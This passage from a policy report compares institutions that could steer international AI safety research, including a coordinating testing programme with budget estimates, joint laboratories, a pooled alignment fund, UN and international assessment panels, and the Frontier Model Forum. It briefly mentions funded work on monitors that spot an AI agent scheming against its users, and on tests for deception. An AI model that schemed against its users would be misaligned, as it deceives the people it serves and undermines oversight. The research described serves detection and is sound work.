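| Possible sponsor | Main task | Staff who test frontier models | American participation | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
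| The Network | Science of evaluation | Yes, in the national institutes | Government, and companies by agreement | None |
| UN telecommunications agency | Communications standards | Hardly any | Government and companies | Government and companies |
| International Science Council | Cooperation among scientists | None | Scientific bodies | Scientific bodies |
| OECD | Economic and technology policy | Hardly any | Government, and companies that report to it | None as a member |
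| World AI Cooperation Organisation | Cooperation and governance | None announced | None | Government |

No candidate sponsor has both people who can test AI models and the participation of the two countries that build most of them. The WMO came close to this in climate research because nearly every country with a climate model was already a member.

### A small club or universal membership

A small group of capable states would be faster than a body with 190 members. The group could agree on a test in weeks, share working attacks under existing secrecy agreements, and assign the work to people who know how to do it. CSIS notes that international AI initiatives already compete for the time of a small number of knowledgeable officials. A 190-member body would need many more of these officials, mainly to represent its members at meetings.

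The club's main weakness is that outsiders may not trust its results. A Brazilian regulator might reasonably ask why tests written in London and Washington should decide whether a model is safe to use in Brazil. The club can also miss dangers that its members don't encounter at home, such as a safeguard that fails in a language nobody in the club speaks. If China is not a member, the club has no say over Chinese models that people in every member country can download.

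Letting every country join would address the Brazilian regulator's objection but would probably make the tests worse. Countries would argue over seats and topics, and a government that disliked a result could try to block its publication. The programme would also have to withhold anything dangerous from most of its members.

Universal membership wouldn't make the funding more secure either. Countries as different in wealth as Japan and Malawi can't pay equal shares, so the UN charges its members roughly according to their wealth. For 2025 to 2027, the United States and China together owe about 42% of its regular budget. A programme that divided its costs the same way would lose about a fifth of its income if either country stopped paying. WMO's unpaid dues show that governments don't always pay even when they are obliged to.

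WCRP's main sponsor is open to every country, but a few countries pay most of the bills and a small committee makes the decisions. In 2021 only nine countries made voluntary contributions to its fund, including China, Russia, Japan and Germany. The United States, an oceanography institute in Qingdao and a meteorology institute in Pune have supported the ocean project's offices. Each government paid for people in its own country, so none had to send money to a rival.

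An AI programme could start with limited membership but keep its low-risk parts open to all countries. The Network's members would pay for it and run the tests. Any country could use the public results, propose tests and nominate scientists to the committee. The International Science Council could appoint some of the committee jointly with the Network, which would give Chinese scientists a place without requiring the American government to accept China as a member. China could contribute more by paying for an office in Beijing or Shanghai that used the same formats and wrote some of the tests.

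American officials might object even to this. A committee with Chinese members could see only the public material, and companies might worry that its choice of tests would favour their Chinese competitors. But the alternative is two separate programmes with no agreed way to compare their results.

### A sketch of a budget

WMO also hosts the small secretariat of CREWS, a fund that helps poorer countries warn people about dangerous weather, and the secretariat's costs are a useful guide. It had an approved budget of US$1.6 million for the year to June 2026 and an estimated US$2.5 million for the following year, including an overhead of 7% (CREWS, 2026). WCRP's four Geneva posts cost an average of about CHF 300,000 each.

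The smallest useful AI secretariat might have five people: a head, two scientists to organise tests and formats, someone to manage the repository, and a lawyer to negotiate access with companies. The figures below are rough assumptions in US dollars.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five staff | $300,000 each, with office and travel | 1,500,000 |
| One committee meeting | 18 members at $4,000 each | 72,000 |
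| Three workshops | 25 paid travellers each, at $4,000 a person | 300,000 |
| Public repository | Storage, software and security | 200,000 |
| Help for poorer members | Travel, translation and grading | 300,000 |
| Host's overhead | 7% | 166,000 |
| **Total** | | **2,538,000** |

This would pay only for coordination. A permanent team that tested every new flagship model would cost more. At the release rate of the first half of 2026, one every eight days, the team would test about 46 models a year. If it used as many tasks as the Network's third exercise, it would run 1,404 on each model, 156 in each of nine languages.

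| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Six engineers | $400,000 each | 2,400,000 |
| Running the tests | 46 models, 1,404 tasks, three runs of each at $5 a run | 969,000 |
| Human checks | One record in ten, ten minutes each, at $60 an hour | 194,000 |
| New questions | 500 at $500 each | 250,000 |
| Host's overhead | 7% | 267,000 |
| **Total** | | **4,080,000** |

The secretariat and the testing team together would cost about $6.6 million a year, which is close to WCRP's total income in 2021. The least certain assumption is the cost of $5 per run. Agents that work for hours can use far more computing power, and at $50 per run the total would rise to about $16 million. Companies could reduce the cost by letting the team use their models for free, which would be a fairly harmless way to contribute. Salaries are also uncertain, because AI companies pay experienced researchers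 much more than $400,000.

If the Network's ten members split $6.6 million equally, each would pay about $660,000. If Kenya contributed question writers and graders instead of money, the other nine would each pay about $735,000. The programme would then lose a ninth of its income if one of them withdrew, whereas WCRP stood to lose nearly half of its income with its American grant.

The sponsors could make the programme's funding even more secure by pledging money three years ahead and capping each government's share at a quarter of the budget. They should also build a reserve equal to a year of the secretariat's costs, since WCRP's reserve softened the effect of the cuts in 2026.

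## Other institutions that could steer the research

A coordinating programme that cost $6.6 million a year would pay for almost no research. Governments and donors could instead spend the money on a joint laboratory, a shared research fund or an assessment panel, or they could leave the steering to a body run by the AI companies. Each of these institutions would influence researchers in a different way.

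### A joint laboratory

The head of a laboratory can assign people to a problem, which a committee of volunteers can't do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international laboratory called the AI Safety Project. It would have its own engineers and a great deal of computing power, and it would recruit leading specialists to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. AI companies would give it access to their models by agreement. The paper gives CERN and ITER, an international fusion experiment, as examples, but the laboratory would not have to belong to governments.

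Ho and colleagues argue for a laboratory partly because it would let countries and companies share the cost of research that benefits all of them. They also hope its reputation and equipment would attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else.

Physicists go to CERN because nobody else has an accelerator like its largest one. An AI laboratory would probably lack that advantage, because the most capable AI models would still be at the companies. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, European states founded CERN in 1954 to do physics on a scale that none of them could afford alone. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build its largest accelerator. An AI laboratory could start much faster, because it could buy chips and add more as it grew.

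Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, worried that a visiting researcher might copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to build another. They suggested limiting the laboratory's membership and controlling what each researcher can see. They also pointed out that many tests need only ordinary use of a model, and that interpretability researchers may not need the latest one. This is a good answer for much of the research, but not for problems that first appear in the newest models.

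Ho and colleagues also question whether the laboratory should take safety researchers away from the companies. People who work next to the developers understand the models better, and a company also needs its own safety experts. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both places to stay close to the models, but this would give them a conflict of interest whenever the laboratory studied their other employer. Chatham House worries that large companies could capture such a laboratory through their greater resources and knowledge. CERN gives each member state one vote on its council, which stops one country from dominating, but this wouldn't prevent capture by companies if only they know how the models work. Ho and colleagues leave open whether a laboratory would be the best way to make progress.

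Some later proposals avoid the access problem by letting an international laboratory build the most powerful models itself. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe three of them. The first two set limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would be the only place allowed to train models with more than 10²³ operations, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵.
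- Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's Multinational AGI Consortium would have the same monopoly above 10²⁴ operations.
- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would send a model to a joint laboratory if its risks went beyond a "tolerable" level.

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times Bilge's lower limit. Companies already sell models above all the numerical limits, so a treaty would have to exempt those models or take them off the market. The United States and China would also have to stop their own companies from building better ones. Getting them to agree to that would be harder than founding the laboratory.

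No government has founded either kind of laboratory. The nearest thing in 2026 is Resolution, a private organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, calls the grant its largest ever for AI safety.

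Resolution shows that a donor can create a large safety laboratory without a treaty. One organisation currently provides all of its funding, though it hopes to find other donors later. Irving's move suggests that a new laboratory may take people from government institutes as well as from companies.

### A pooled funder

A fund can steer researchers who stay at their universities. It chooses the subject of a call for proposals, decides which ones to accept, and pays people for their time. WCRP can do little more than encourage others to do these things.

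Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. New partners had raised this to £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The partners now include:

- the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and two British public funders;
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services;
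- the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller donors and investors.

The first call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their research plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants averaging roughly £450,000. The fund can also provide computing power and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

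The fund has a good deal of influence over the research because the institute's staff worked on the plans with applicants before the final decision. TEAMx's partners were not allowed to help British applicants in this way.

The grants also seem to have brought new people into the field. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein, best known as a theoretical physicist, is working with Surya Ganguli on a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Silverstein and the economists would probably have spent less time on alignment without the money.

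That is still a guess, but the institute could check it without much effort by finding out what happened to the applicants behind the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down. Those proposals were presumably not much worse than the weakest successful ones. If most of the applicants found money elsewhere and did the work anyway, the grants made less difference than they appear to. If most went back to other subjects, the fund did change what researchers spend their time on.

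Quinn, a technology journalist, asks whether money for safety can keep pace with the growth of the AI industry. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million, less than a quarter of Resolution's grant. But a few dozen professors and their students cost much less than training a frontier model, and 60 projects are many for such a small field.

The lack of a second round is more worrying. In February the UK AI Security Institute said that applications would open again in the summer. By August they were closed, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An economist who has just learned about alignment may go back to ordinary economics if nobody can say when the next call will be.

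Company donors are a further difficulty. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and says it wants to support ideas from outside the large companies. That motive is reasonable, but researchers hoping for another grant might hesitate to embarrass a donor. Pooling the money reduces this pressure, because a government institute runs the competition and no company pays for a particular project.

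The field is so small that other conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. The fund's advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, according to the UK government. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, received one of the grants. This doesn't show that either man influenced a decision, since reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals. But the fund should publish its rules on who must stay out of which decisions.

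A grant may include credits for ordinary use of a company's models, but some projects need deeper access that money can't buy. Several of the donors develop frontier models, so they could offer this access to a few projects as part of their contribution.

### An assessment panel

Two international panels now summarise the evidence on AI. The older one writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, covers the abilities of general-purpose AI, its risks and the available safeguards, and makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), they had full discretion over the content, although 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated someone to an advisory panel.

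The UN General Assembly created the other institution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Its 40 members come from every UN region and serve in a personal capacity, according to CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The panel released its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven domains, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing abilities. According to the United Nations (2026), the first comprehensive report is due in 2027 and will inform a meeting of governments in New York that May. The panel also plans shorter briefs on subjects that change quickly.

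Neither panel does experiments, but a panel can influence research by asking for it, as the IPCC's needs and deadlines influenced CMIP's Assessment Fast Track. The AI panels create much weaker demand for research. According to the UK government, the first *International AI Safety Report* named several subjects for further research, including how fast AI's abilities will grow, how models work internally and how to make them behave reliably. These are sensible subjects, but no laboratory could tell from them what to measure or when to finish. The first Singapore Consensus used the report as its starting point, but it produced another list of subjects rather than an experiment.

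The UN panel could ask for something more exact. Fudan University notes that the panel's first report has a section on gaps in the evidence and next steps, which would be a good place for the request. For example, the panel could ask how often ten named models fulfil dangerous requests in ten languages, with at least two institutes testing each model. If the tests began in early December 2026 and went at the pace of the Network's second joint exercise, a summary would be ready by late February, in time for the meeting in New York, but the full report would not be ready until late June.

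A panel would also need someone to answer its requests. Ho and colleagues note that a recent IPCC assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while there is relatively little research on the risks of advanced AI. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) add in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* that much of the latest data belongs to companies, and that there was no way to use it in the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. A panel can ask companies to publish more but has nothing to offer them in return.

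The IPCC model still appeals to people who try to estimate AI's risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. The participants liked that many groups build their own climate models and a separate body compares the results. They expected AI risk to need several models too, because disagreements between models can show which assumptions matter most.

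Their work suggests that a panel should ask AI testers for the data that risk modellers lack. Someone estimating the risk of a cyberattack, for example, needs to know how much a real attacker would gain from an AI model, but most AI tests use simplified tasks that are easy to repeat. Risk modellers currently often fill this gap with experts' guesses. A panel that based its conclusions on these risk models would have a strong reason to ask for the missing numbers.

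The workshop also discussed the IPCC's faults. Because the IPCC works by consensus, governments that prefer low estimates can press for them, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the higher projections. Jackson and colleagues expect AI companies to press for low estimates too. The IPCC is also slow. Its summaries need line-by-line approval from 195 governments, and Pouget and colleagues put the whole cycle at five to seven years.

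Pouget and colleagues recommended dividing the work between a slow UN report that governments would help to write and a yearly report on advanced AI by independent scientists. The UN instead chose independent experts and yearly reports, so the two panels are more alike than Pouget and colleagues had recommended. The UN's choice avoids the IPCC's delays and some of its political bargaining, but governments may feel less bound by a text they have not argued over. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN report might pay less attention to risk and still lack the authority that comes from governments' involvement.

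Critics also question whether the UN panel is independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has not explained how it secures and demonstrates its independence. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

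The panel has no money, models or legal powers, so its influence depends almost entirely on whether people trust it. Conflicts of interest could weaken that trust even if the panel's findings are correct. Excluding everyone with a conflict might leave the panel knowing too little about frontier models, but it could publish each member's financial interests and keep members from working on sections that affect them.

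### An industry body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and managing the risks of frontier models. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in their models. Its advantage is that its members employ many of the researchers and own many of the models. If they agreed on a better test for deception, their safety teams could start using it on unreleased models the same week.

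The Forum also runs a small fund for outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, who share more than $5 million. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that can spot an agent scheming against its users without seeing inside the model. The California Institute of Technology is working on ways to detect biological threats.

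The Forum is not independent, because its members pay for it and sit on its board. It is therefore unlikely to tell them to stop training larger models or to fund research into whether they release models too soon. Its calls for proposals mostly concern misuse and faulty agents, which companies want to prevent anyway. Its members are also all American, which would limit trust in the Forum in other countries.

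The Forum's defenders can reply that companies see problems long before anyone else does, and that outsiders would learn less without the Forum. The Forum also deserves credit for choosing Apollo, which has published unflattering results about Forum members' models. This makes the Forum a useful source of methods and warnings. It is still a poor judge of its own members, and the standards organisation that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch by early 2027 would be too.

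### Comparing the five

The table compares a coordinating programme with the four other institutions. Most entries are judgements, because only some of these institutions exist and none has existed for long.

| Institution | Power over money | Access to models | Speed | Legitimacy | What it could steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating programme | Only its own running costs | Open-weight and released models, others by agreement | Weeks for a test if it has permanent staff, otherwise months | High if many countries take part | What researchers measure, and to some extent which problems they study |
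| Joint laboratory | Full control of its own budget | By agreement, unless a treaty lets it build models | Years to found by treaty, then fast | Depends on which countries join | Measurement, problems, money and staff, but mainly inside the laboratory |
| Pooled funder | Strong, through grants | Mostly ordinary use | About seven months from launch to first awards | Fair, but weaker if companies give much of the money | Problems, money and staff, mainly at universities and non-profits |
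| Assessment panel | None | None of its own | About a year per report | Potentially the highest, if people trust its independence | Problems, and measurement if it makes exact requests |
| Industry body | Small grants, and some influence on members' spending | The best, through its members | Fast when members agree | Low outside the industry | Measurement inside companies, and problems that members want solved |

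None of the five institutions could move many people inside the companies from making models more capable to making them safe. An industry body comes closest, but its members would have to want the change.

### Which pairs would work together

An assessment panel and a coordinating programme would complement each other best. The panel would specify which figures it needed and by when, and the programme would arrange the tests. The panel would then report the results to governments, including the names of companies that had refused to take part. This would give companies some reason to cooperate, which neither institution could do as well alone. The arrangement would also give the Network a reason to hold regular joint exercises.

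A programme would also work well with a pooled funder. If joint tests showed automated graders missing the same kind of dangerous answer in several languages, the funder could open a call for better graders within months. It should keep part of its money for proposals unrelated to the programme's priorities, so that one committee's mistakes don't spread through the whole field.

The Frontier Model Forum could tell a programme which tests Forum members had found useless and which faults they had seen in unreleased models. The programme should still choose the questions, grade the answers and negotiate access with each company separately. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that an organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them, and the same reasoning applies to a body that the developers own.

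Ho and colleagues suggest combining a laboratory with an assessment panel, since either could gradually take on the other's work. Combining them would save money and give the panel people who know the models well. But the panel would then have to judge its own laboratory's results, and governments might suspect it of exaggerating a danger to get a larger budget. The laboratory and panel could share data and still have separate leaders.

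Separate institutions may share the same leaders. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and advises the Alignment Project. He also helped write both editions of the Singapore Consensus and helped propose the AI Safety Project. His reputation probably helped several of these efforts start, and he can easily pass information between them. But if he overlooked a danger, several institutions might overlook it together, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Choosing a different chair for any new programme would be an easy way to reduce this risk.
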